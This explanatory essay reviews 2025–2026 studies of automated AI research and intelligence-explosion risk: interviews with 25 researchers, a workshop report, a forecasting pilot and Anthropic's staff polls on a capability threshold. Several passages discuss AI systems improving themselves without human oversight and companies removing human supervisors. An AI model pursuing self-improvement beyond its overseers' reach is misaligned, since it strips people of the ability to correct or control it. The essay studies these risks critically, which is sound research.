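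Participant 1, who works at a frontier AI company, thought that a model that is really good at coding is already almost good enough for machine-learning research and "maybe needs a little bit of actual work". Most of the sceptics' objections concern the remaining gap between coding and research.

In his August 2026 article, Field adds to the third stage the condition that results improve when people stop supervising. This makes the stage much harder to reach, because a system could complete a research cycle alone and still do worse than a supervised one. The condition also matters for control, because once supervision makes the results worse, a company that wants to win has a reason to drop it. Participant 12, a professor in China, expected companies to "try to remove the humans, by all means" when people became the bottleneck.

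Of the 25 participants, 23 were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, and the other two disliked the term. The 23 did not necessarily expect one, since Field had asked them about it, they had very different dates and speeds in mind, and some were only speculating.

### A clear path or major obstacles

Participants disagreed about whether the path to automated AI research was already fairly clear. By Field's count, 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed this expected scaling trends to continue until AI systems could match human AI researchers. Scaling means improving models mainly by using more compute and data.

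The paper's text doesn't include this count, and the groups in its figure add up to 22 people, not 21. The wording matters more than the one-person difference. The figure's category is "clear trajectory", and a path can be clear without consisting of more scaling. Field and colleagues' main example of this view is Participant 13, a professor who expected AI to search through the many choices that affect a model's performance, including hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. Participant 13 saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work in this way. Someone could agree with that and still think that making language models bigger was bringing smaller and smaller gains.

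The 12 weren't necessarily predicting an intelligence explosion either, only that AI systems would get as far as human researchers.

People who saw major obstacles could still expect a lot from AI. Participant 17, a PhD student, doubted that current language models could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected that within a year or two AI would find significantly more efficient ways to do pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model.

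### Compute, data and ideas

In 16 interviews, participants mentioned something that could limit or redirect progress towards autonomous AI research. Compute came up in 11 interviews, but not all of these participants thought it would prevent an intelligence explosion. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by scaling up, while others thought physical limits might be a real barrier. Data came up in five interviews. Participant 3 could see no other limit, and thought data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

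Participants also disagreed about how capable a system must be before it can keep improving without help. Participant 1 called this threshold the "bootstrapping level" and suggested a simple test: whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. A model that can do this can train on its better answers and keep improving without a person marking them. Participant 1 argued that human time would then stop being a major constraint.

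The sceptics replied that such a process would get stuck in a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. They thought an AI system would need fundamental breakthroughs to escape and continue without human oversight.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Owen's eight interviewees had made much the same distinction a year earlier. Many of Field's participants said that AI lacked creativity, but two thought the real difficulty for AI systems, which can already produce ideas in bulk, was validation, or telling good ideas from bad ones.

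A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is a breakthrough and testing an idea takes a day on a company's chips. If the company picks ideas to test at random, it needs about 1,000 days of testing for each breakthrough, and producing ideas a million times faster won't help. If an AI judge keeps 90% of the breakthroughs and rejects 90% of the other ideas, the company needs about 112 days of testing for each breakthrough. If the judge rejects 99% of the other ideas, the company needs about 12 days.

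Good judgement can replace a lot of compute, so the two obstacles that participants mentioned most, ideas and compute, partly overlap. A system with excellent research taste would ease both.

Participant 17 was pessimistic about AI acquiring this taste. Most research ideas are mediocre, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few that are extremely valuable. Machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data, but here they would have to learn about rare exceptions.

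### The case for an intelligence explosion

The believers relied partly on evidence from recent years. They cited METR's time horizons and scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. They also said that earlier objections had proved wrong. Participant 10, who used to work at a frontier company, said people inside these companies remember the arguments sceptics made two and four years earlier, and that those arguments "just turned out to be false".

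A good argument for an explosion has to show that AI can take over AI research and that the gains will compound. On the first point, Field argues that AI research is unusually well suited to automation because developers can check automatically whether code works. This makes models far easier to train on programming than on music or literature, where success is largely subjective. The leading companies are also building automated researchers.

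Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar case in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). He concluded, mainly from public information, that everything needed to automate the engineering of today's AI systems was in place. He was more cautious about new ideas, writing that if scaling trends continue, people should prepare for models that may be creative enough to replace human researchers in finding new directions.

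The best argument for compounding comes from Forethought. Suppose AI software becomes twice as efficient, but the next doubling takes 1.7 times as much research effort because the easiest ideas are gone. A company with human researchers has to hire more of them, but if the researchers are automated, the more efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many. The company then has twice the research effort but needs only 1.7 times as much, so the next doubling comes sooner. If one doubling takes six months, the next takes about five, and the one after that a little over four.

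By the same reasoning, progress could also slow down. If each doubling needed 2.3 times as much effort as the last, each would take 15% longer than the one before. Forethought compared past improvements in AI software with the growth in research effort and found that the software had probably improved faster, which favours acceleration. But it measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Companies were also giving those researchers more compute for experiments, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra compute.

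### The case against one

According to Field, the most common reason for doubting that recursive self-improvement is near was that general intelligence may need a breakthrough that gradual improvement won't produce. Participants suggested that AI lacked memory, creativity, taste, or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

The strongest version of this argument is compatible with nearly everything the believers say about coding. Developers can train a model to write better code because they can check the result. But nobody can check in the same way which new hypotheses will turn out to matter, and there are few examples of paradigm-shifting ideas to learn from. AI systems might become superb engineers and still depend on people to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. In that case, progress would speed up until human judgement became the bottleneck, then stay at roughly that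 pace.

Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can reply that AI research results can be checked, though not immediately. A researcher who tries a new training method finds out fairly soon whether the model has improved. Participant 17 contrasted this with drug discovery, where a single result can take months or years of laboratory work. It is also unclear whether an intelligence explosion needs paradigm shifts, since a very large number of ordinary improvements might be enough.

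Neither side has shown whether paradigm-shifting ideas are better versions of what models already produce or a different kind of idea. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that experts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve the disagreement.

Participant 6, who works at a frontier company, objected to the idea that an explosion isn't happening today but "one day somebody will try it and get it working". The participant expected gradual change that people could observe. Gradual change could still compound, so this is mainly an objection to a sudden start.

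### Worried and doubtful at once

Twenty of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, even though 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth. Only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

At least 11 of the 25 researchers must belong to both of the first two groups, since 20 were worried and 16 were doubtful. These views are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10% may well think it the most serious AI risk.

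The count of 16 is also a weak measure of doubt. Field and colleagues report that possible constraints come up in 16 transcripts, and later that 16 contain scepticism about explosive growth because of technical constraints. These are probably the same 16. If so, the count may include people who named compute as a constraint but expected companies to get around it. In his article, Field writes that 16 interviewees were sceptical about positive feedback, "or the 'recursive' part of RSI [recursive self-improvement] specifically". That is a stronger claim, because a person can expect feedback and still doubt that it will be explosive.

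The count of 20 researchers who called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks has a similar problem. Field's article says that participants "ranked" it among the worst risks, but the question guide contains no ranking exercise. Field asked how worried they were about it compared with other AI risks. Claude then sorted them into "minimal concern", "serious risk" and "primary AI risk" for the paper's figure on the subject. The 20 may well combine the last two categories, although "serious risk" is milder than "one of the most severe and urgent".

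The remaining five would then be the people with minimal concern. Two clearly rejected the idea, and Field and colleagues say a "larger subset" was unconcerned without rejecting it. The total would be five if that subset, most of which came from academia, had three members.

The participants' reasons for worry help explain why so many doubters were worried too. In 18 transcripts, participants described automated AI research as amplifying other AI risks. Participant 2 called it a "superset worry". For example, if AI makes it easier to design biological weapons, faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. This concern doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because even doubling the pace of progress would halve the time available.

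In 17 of the 25 transcripts, researchers raise what Field and colleagues call adaptation lag, the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. Regulators and other institutions would be dealing with last year's systems. This fear also depends more on how fast AI improves than on whether the improvements compound. Field writes that "nearly everyone" he spoke with expected AI to improve faster than people could evaluate, measure and govern it, which overstates the result if he is relying on those 17 transcripts.

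Other concerns were less common. In six transcripts, researchers mention power concentrating in whichever company or country automates research first, because it could then improve its systems too fast for anyone else to catch up. In six, they mention people, including researchers, losing their jobs or relevance. In three, they mention commercial pressure to use the systems quickly at the expense of safety.

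The abstract of the March 2026 version lists power concentration and progress behind closed doors as the concerns participants raised most often, but by the paper's own counts, power concentration came up a third as often as the amplification of other risks. Field writes that six interviewees "expected a winner-take-all dynamic", but the paper reports only that six raised power concentration as a concern and that Participant 8 was particularly worried about such a dynamic.

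### Companies and universities

Field and colleagues found that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles. Researchers who had left frontier companies had mixed views, while those in nonprofits and elsewhere in industry mostly expected obstacles.

The main comparison is between six company researchers and seven academics, since the other three people in these groups had no clear position. The difference could easily have been different if a few other people had accepted Field's invitation. Participant 13, the paper's main example of someone who sees a clear path, is a professor. Participant 6, who objected to the all-or-nothing picture, works at a company.

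The accounts of workplace culture are more convincing than the counts. All seven company researchers had thought about these scenarios and said their colleagues discussed them regularly, encouraged by their leaders. Participant 7 said these discussions included colleagues who didn't believe in human-level AI. Academics often hadn't thought much about the scenarios, and Participant 17 doubted that most AI researchers think about them at all. Participant 13 said academics treat criticism as a sign of knowledge: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

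Participants offered three explanations for the divide.

**Selection.** Believers leave universities for companies, where they can influence the technology and get high salaries and large research budgets. This would produce a divide between the two groups even if working at a company never changed anyone's mind, so this explanation gives outsiders no reason to trust either side more.

**Closeness to progress.** Company researchers have repeatedly watched their own systems exceed expectations, and they see evidence that outsiders can't. Unlike selection, this is a reason to give their views extra weight. When METR estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also saw no bottlenecks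 or strongly diminishing returns so far, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But all this evidence predates full automation.

The incentive to impress investors explains companies' public claims better than it explains what researchers said in the interviews, because an anonymous employee has little to gain from hyping a product to Field. Still, people who own shares in a company may sincerely come to believe claims that make those shares more valuable.

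The four former employees could in principle help to separate these explanations, because they saw the progress from the inside but no longer draw a salary from a frontier company. If closeness to progress made people believers, former employees should hold similar views to current ones. If salaries did, former employees should be more sceptical. Their views were mixed and don't clearly support either explanation. Four people are also too few to draw a conclusion from, and some may have left because of their doubts.

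By 2026, the company and university camps were at least working together. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, and university researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song. Field also mentions a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement at the ICLR conference.

Researchers' views may vary with their location as well as their employer. Participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism there, and several described similar attitudes in Germany and the United Kingdom. Participant 12 said that Chinese companies concentrate on applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". The same participant said both that people in China don't think an intelligence explosion is possible and that they think it is years away, which are different views. Field and colleagues call the international comparison speculative.

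### Whether companies would keep the best systems

Twenty participants clearly said what they thought companies would do with models that could significantly speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer. Some of the six thought it would depend on the company, since Meta, for instance, had a more open culture than OpenAI.

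The abstract's figure of 17 out of 25 must cover a broader category. Adding the mixed answers to the internal ones gives only 16. The abstract's wording is that systems will be "increasingly reserved" for companies or governments, so the 17 could include someone who expected public versions to continue but fall behind. Field and colleagues don't explain how they got 17. The safer figure for people who expected companies to keep these models to themselves is 10 out of 20.

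The reasons are more informative than either total.

| Outcome | Reason | Transcripts | How it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep internal | Competitive advantage | 12 | Releasing the model would speed up rivals' research too |
| Keep internal | Limited compute | 10 | Chips that serve customers can't run research |
| Keep internal | Security | 6 | Outsiders could copy or misuse the model |
| Release | Need for money | 10 | Investors want to see growing revenue |
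| Release | Government intervention | 7 | Officials could demand access, testing or disclosure |
| Release | Business model and culture | 6 | Some companies value openness or depend on selling access |
| Release | Customers' expertise | 4 | Other industries know valuable uses that AI companies don't |
| Release | Secrets leak | 3 | Employees change jobs, spies steal, rivals make the same discovery |

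Some researchers gave reasons for an outcome they didn't predict. For example, twelve mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for companies to keep the models internal, but only ten expected companies to do so.

Participant 10 argued that if $100,000 of compute can do AI research that would otherwise cost $1,000,000 in salaries, a company should use its chips for research unless customers will pay ten times what the compute costs. Participant 23, a start-up founder, thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and "holding a model back is expensive".

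Participant 18 expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper, smaller models trained to imitate it, a method called distillation. Companies would still earn revenue, and their best systems would be harder for rivals to copy. This seems the most plausible of the predictions, and it would let companies keep some models internal and make others public.

Government intervention is also hard to classify as release. Participant 4 thought that if a company kept such a system secret, "the FBI would raid them". A raid might give officials, but no one else, access to the system. When participants said "internal", they generally meant withheld from the public, not necessarily from governments.

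### Red lines and transparency

Participants disagreed about whether red lines, limits that should trigger a big response if crossed, were a good idea. The paper's text doesn't give the numbers on each side. Its figure covers 19 people, including some who were unsure, but omits four of the nine academics because they expressed no clear view. The figure therefore represents academics' opinions less well than those of other participants.

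Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them, including how to specify them. A rule against "autonomous self-improvement" directly addresses what people fear, but such improvement is hard to measure. A rule based on a test score is easy to apply, but a harmless system might exceed the score and a dangerous one might not reach it. Participant 24, a forecasting researcher, said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it gets from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

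Enforcement is also harder because "self-improvement" is vague. One participant mentioned compiler optimisation. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, so an AI system that improves the compiler may also make its own successor cheaper to train. A broad ban would cover routine engineering like this, but narrowing it might exempt the work that mattered. Participant 5 thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and others thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

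Participant 10 said that a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Participant 4 expected that some thresholds that sound alarming now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

Participant 8 made a point in favour of fixed rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes be wrong, but everyone can see when someone has broken it, and a company can't argue its way around it as easily as it might sway an official's judgement.

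Many participants who doubted red lines preferred transparency. They suggested requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they had automated and to reveal more about their internal systems. Participant 25 wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" so that governments could make decisions as things developed.

Reporting rules share some problems with red lines, since someone still has to define what companies must report and check whether they are telling the truth. But a badly chosen reporting threshold mostly creates extra paperwork, which is less harmful than stopping valuable research with a badly chosen ban. People who are uncertain therefore have a good reason to prefer reporting, though it won't stop a company that has decided to go ahead.

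Claims about how many participants supported transparency get stronger from the results section to the abstract to Field's article. In the results section, five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often unprompted. The abstract says almost all participants favoured transparency measures. The article says they "universally agreed" on two priorities: visibility into AI developments and the government's capacity to forecast them and build safeguards.

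The first two claims can both be true, since a person may welcome transparency without preferring it to red lines. But Field and colleagues give no count for "almost all", and none of the 14 main questions was specifically about transparency. "Universally" has even less support, since the paper doesn't report government capacity as a theme, and universal agreement would have to include the two people who dismissed recursive self-improvement. Only the figure of five clear preferences has a stated basis.

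### Field's own conclusions

Field's article summarizes the interviews and argues for action by the US government. He wants Congress to question AI companies under oath, a government body called CAISI to maintain its own time-horizon test, and the government to fund research on verifying AI treaties. He also suggests that CAISI regularly interview company researchers anonymously. Repeated interviews could show when the same people changed their minds.

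These are Field's recommendations, and the paper doesn't report how many participants would have supported them. Field, a doctoral student at the University of Louisville, was already worried about the long-term future. In a January essay, he warned that humans could fall so far behind AI that they lose out through natural selection (Field, 2026). He says in his article that the 25 interviews made the case for concern harder for him to dismiss.

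His opinions don't discredit the interviews, but the article often states the findings more strongly than the paper does. For example, it says the researchers "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible", although two of them did.

A few quotations also changed between the paper and the article. In the paper, Participant 10 says that "the large part" of the divide is first-hand experience of progress, and in the article this becomes "the largest difference". The paper paraphrases Participant 8's fear of one actor gaining permanent control over AI's future, while the article puts nearly the same words in quotation marks as the participant's own. Participant 18's remark about not releasing a base model appears in two slightly different forms within the paper itself. These differences barely affect the meaning, but only someone with the transcripts could say which version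 is accurate.

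## Workshop, forecasting panel, staff polls and open letter, 2025 and 2026

Field interviewed his participants one at a time, so believers and sceptics did not have to answer each other. Georgetown's CSET had brought both groups together in July 2025, the month before he began. In August, METR published probabilities, which Field's question guide didn't cover. By the end of the year, Anthropic was using a staff poll to help judge how dangerous a new model was.

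### Two camps in one room

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a day and a half of closed-door discussion among AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The report does not give the number of participants but names 20 people, 14 as authors and six in the acknowledgements. One of the 20, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that Field summarised for his participants. Another, Sayash Kapoor, co-wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which Toner and colleagues cite as an example of the opposite view.

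Most participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every domain. The other expected slower progress that levels off while AI is still worse than people in at least some important areas. Toner and colleagues don't report how many people were in each cluster, or how many had no strong view.

The two sides kept misunderstanding each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ideas.

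| Model | What AI automates | What happens to progress | What humans do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, explosion | A growing share of all the work | The speed-up grows from perhaps 20% to 10, 100 and 1,000 times, because faster progress soon removes each bottleneck | Less and less, until almost nothing |
| Productivity multiplier, fizzle | A growing share of all the work | Each gain is too small to drive the next, and capabilities level off early | Less and less |
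| Amdahl's law | Only some kinds of work, such as coding and running experiments | It speeds up, but only as far as the remaining human work allows | The work AI can't do |
| Expanding pie | One existing activity after another | It may be very fast, but keeps needing new kinds of contribution | New work that AI can't yet do |

The first two models differ only on the most important question, which is whether the gains compound. An announcement that AI was doing 90% of a company's research would fit both, so figures on the share of automated work can't show which model is right.

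In the expanding-pie model, the least familiar of the four, automation creates new research tasks. Suppose a researcher used to run ten experiments a month and AI agents now run 10,000. Somebody has to work out which results to trust, a job that barely existed before. If new tasks keep appearing, a list of research tasks like Owen's will be out of date before AI has automated everything on it.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

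The report claims that evidence may not bring the clusters together in time, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it.

Toner and colleagues illustrate this with an example for each side. Someone who expects slow progress might see advanced models' struggles with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the models just need better software tools and will then catch up quickly. In the other example, someone who expects fast progress points to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. Someone who expects slow progress can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

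The fast side was right about the bottleneck in the first example. On OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks that a model does with a mouse and keyboard, Anthropic reported a score of 44.4% for Claude Opus 4.1 and later 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). But a sceptic can now reply, as the slow side does in the second example, that OSWorld tasks are short and easy to score. The argument therefore continues on a new point, much as Toner and colleagues predicted.

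They may still be too pessimistic. Both sides expect AI to get better at research tasks, so better test scores don't favour either, but other kinds of evidence could. The expanding-pie model gains support if researchers at AI companies keep having to take on new types of work, and loses support if they run out of things to do. Toner and colleagues want companies to disclose indicators including how the mix of human tasks is changing and how quickly training methods improve.

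Timing is a bigger problem than interpretation. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research skills on a ladder with four rungs:

1. Software and hardware engineering.
2. Conducting experiments.
3. Coming up with ideas.
4. Strategy and leadership.

They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and warned that there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation. The test published later in 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 directed experiments, covers some of the third rung. An Amdahl's-law sceptic would expect AI to get stuck on the fourth.

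### What the workshop agreed on

Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing for one. They disagreed widely about how likely it is and how it compares with other AI risks. Field found similar views among his 25 researchers a few weeks later.

Participants also disagreed about whether an AI system that can do AI research would be good at anything else, a question the interview studies had mostly left out. Some thought it obviously would. Others thought that AI companies have excellent data on their own work but would have to collect new data, at considerable cost, for medicine, manufacturing or running a business.

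According to Toner and colleagues, how soon changes inside an AI company would reach the rest of the economy depends mainly on two things. The first is sample efficiency, or how much data a system needs to learn a new task. The second is how far a field depends on serial experimentation, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. If automated researchers learned quickly from little data and could practise in simulations, the changes would spread soon. Otherwise there would be a delay, which could give governments time to respond. An intelligence explosion in software could therefore have little effect outside the companies for a while.

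On policy, the group was most interested in transparency but didn't settle on strong recommendations. Some participants with government experience said that AI companies already share a good deal with officials informally, and that a strict legal duty to disclose might give company lawyers more control over what gets shared. A badly designed reporting law could therefore leave a government knowing less. Field's interviewees don't seem to have raised this point.

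A workshop lets participants talk with each other, which they can't do in a private interview. These discussions later led to a joint article by authors from both camps on the common ground between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology". Participants also described their own work to each other. An employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to build about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

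The main loss compared with interviews is that readers can't follow any individual's reasoning, because the workshop report attributes views only to "some participants" and "others". In Field's study, readers can see that Participant 17 is optimistic on some points and not on others. Company employees at the workshop were also speaking in front of competitors and officials, which might have made them more careful than they would be with one interviewer. The people who summarised the discussion had taken part in it, and several had well-known opinions.

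Toner and colleagues see a use for interviews, rating researchers' own impressions as both especially valuable and especially feasible to collect. Only two of their other indicators receive both ratings. They add that such impressions sometimes mislead, citing METR's trial in which programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Eighteen forecasters and a threefold acceleration

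METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasters included eight AI experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site.

The organisers used "expert" to mean someone with technical experience in machine learning or experience of forecasting AI progress, not necessarily a leading AI researcher. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in an AI-related field, and three others had done machine-learning research. The forecasts are weak evidence of opinion inside the AI companies, which limits how far they can be compared with the interviews.

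The main question was about effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

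This is a threefold acceleration, which means cubing the annual growth factor rather than tripling it. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold each year from 2018 to 2024, or a million-fold in total, it would then have to grow a million-fold in two years to count, or a thousand-fold each year.

The deadline is also tight, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by about the start of 2027, 16 months after METR published the results. Much of the growth could come late in the period, but someone who expected automated research to take off in 2030 should still have given a low probability.

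| Outcome | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

METR concludes that seeing AI compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians falls from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but nearly all of that change comes from the superforecasters.

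That is a strange result. If a single forecaster gave 20% and then 20.5%, it would mean either that they were already nearly sure AI would succeed at such projects or that they thought success made little difference. I would be wary of concluding much from the half-point difference, because medians don't have to be consistent the way one person's beliefs should be, and in a group of eight, one or two people can shift the median noticeably.

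The two groups diverged again when they imagined a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. Given that agreement, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This fits the workshop's argument quite well, because the groups drew different conclusions from the same hypothetical fact.

Both groups agreed that results on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take a person about a day, would be nearly worthless as evidence. Many forecasters already expected AI to surpass the best humans on it by 2027. One wrote that companies would end up training for the test, even if unintentionally. Another thought the tasks left out novelty and open-ended planning, and cited Owen's interviews as evidence that these matter.

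Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about consequences. The four extreme events included global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. When asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters had started so low that their estimates stayed small. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it would have arrived. They doubted that energy use would be transformed, because they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention.

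METR calls the results only suggestive. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some seem to have understood the terms differently despite the careful definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a later and separate panel, experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts on most questions. Where they differed, experts usually expected more progress.

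The pilot's forecasts can be checked against events, which is a great advantage over interviews, but its question is narrow. Extra chips alone could in principle produce a threefold acceleration, although the forecasters thought this unlikely and considered improvements made after a model's main training the most likely to speed up. Such an acceleration would also fit only three years of progress into one, well short of what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion.

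### Anthropic polls its heaviest users

Anthropic polled its staff on whether a finished model could already replace a junior colleague. The company's safety policy contained a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to argue that the model was either aligned or monitored well enough not to pose an unacceptable risk.

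Until late 2025, Anthropic could use tests to rule out that a model could do a junior researcher's job, since a model that failed at the short daily tasks couldn't do the whole job. It could no longer do so with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.604 on one internal set of research tasks, above the cutoff of 0.6. Passing didn't show that the model could do the job, which also involves weeks of self-directed work with other people, so Anthropic also relied on its employees' judgement.

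| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polled | 18 | 16 |
| Question | Can it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools? |
| Published result | Nobody thought so | Nobody thought so |
| Complication | Two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Five first gave a different answer, and one of them never answered directly |
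| Weight in the decision | One input among several | A primary basis |

The first poll was fairly thorough. Anthropic recruited most of the 18 participants from the 30 employees who most used Claude Code, its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research work, taking notes and keeping transcripts. Unlike Owen's and Forethought's interviewees, who had to imagine an AI system, they were judging one they had used. If even such heavy users thought it couldn't replace a junior researcher, that is decent evidence that it couldn't.

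Anthropic could have ruled out the threshold with a much weaker result. It required that fewer than half of participants think the model could replace a junior researcher, and that their median estimate of its productivity boost be below threefold. Eight of the 18 could have answered yes to the first question and the result would still have met that condition.

The median participant reported a 100% productivity improvement, or working twice as fast. The mean was 220%, or 3.2 times as fast, so a few people must have reported very large gains. Heavy users are the people most likely to overrate a tool, and METR's trial is a reason to distrust everyone's estimates. The written comments seem more useful. Participants found that Opus 4.5 excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked a human employee's grasp of the overall goal, which is roughly the weakness Owen's interviewees had expected.

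### The follow-up that changed five answers

The February 2026 ruling on Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the staff poll and on general impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could fully automate an entry-level role with current or near-future scaffolding, though some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools.

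METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how the answers became unanimous. Five of the 16 participants at first chose an option other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the original question. METR therefore considered the phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

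Checking whether people have understood a question is sensible, but Anthropic checked only those whose answers implied higher risk. If two people misread the question and overrated the model, while two others misread it and underrated the model, following up with only the first pair would remove their errors and leave the others in place. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

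The lowest option was a more serious flaw. It read "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% had to tick the same box. The result would have been the same if all 15 respondents had thought the model had a 40% chance of replacing a junior researcher within three months. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

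The wording also leaned towards a reassuring answer. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level at issue, and participants read in the first line that their answers were a main input on ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Field's question about an intelligence explosion was mildly leading, but much less so. Field also promised participants anonymity, while Anthropic's participants were answering their employer, who could message them about their answers.

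METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The review wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

METR's broader objection is that the poll used the wrong threshold. If AI handled all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction, it would not have fully replaced a researcher, but progress might still become dramatically faster. Sixteen honest, well-calibrated employees could therefore all answer no during such an acceleration.

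Anthropic has also published a measure that depends less on such yes-or-no judgements. Chan and colleagues cite its estimate that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. This is still the company's own figure, but unlike the poll, it can show partial automation.

### What a signature means

Some researchers have also stated their views under their own names, in the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and in the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Unlike anonymous interviewees, they can be held accountable for those views.

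But a signature on an open letter shows very little about why someone agrees with it. One signatory might want slower AI development because they expect an intelligence explosion, while another might think an explosion is impossible and worry about cyberattacks or jobs. An interviewer would quickly discover the difference.

A jointly written paper is more informative because it contains an argument. The September paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Only three list a frontier AI company as an affiliation: Pachocki at OpenAI, and Clark and the economist Anton Korinek at Anthropic. Most of the rest work at universities or policy organisations, and several are not AI researchers.

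Their joint position is more cautious than the list of names might suggest. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They consider an intelligence explosion possible and consistent with the evidence so far, but write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one. They give no probability that one will happen, so an author who puts it at 5% and one who puts it at 70% could both accept the text.

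The paper's projected tenfold acceleration after full automation shows how conditional the argument is. They model the growth rate of software quality, A, as proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research labour adds to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Estimates from three subfields of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then makes growth about 1.31 times as fast (2^0.39), so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and growth is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

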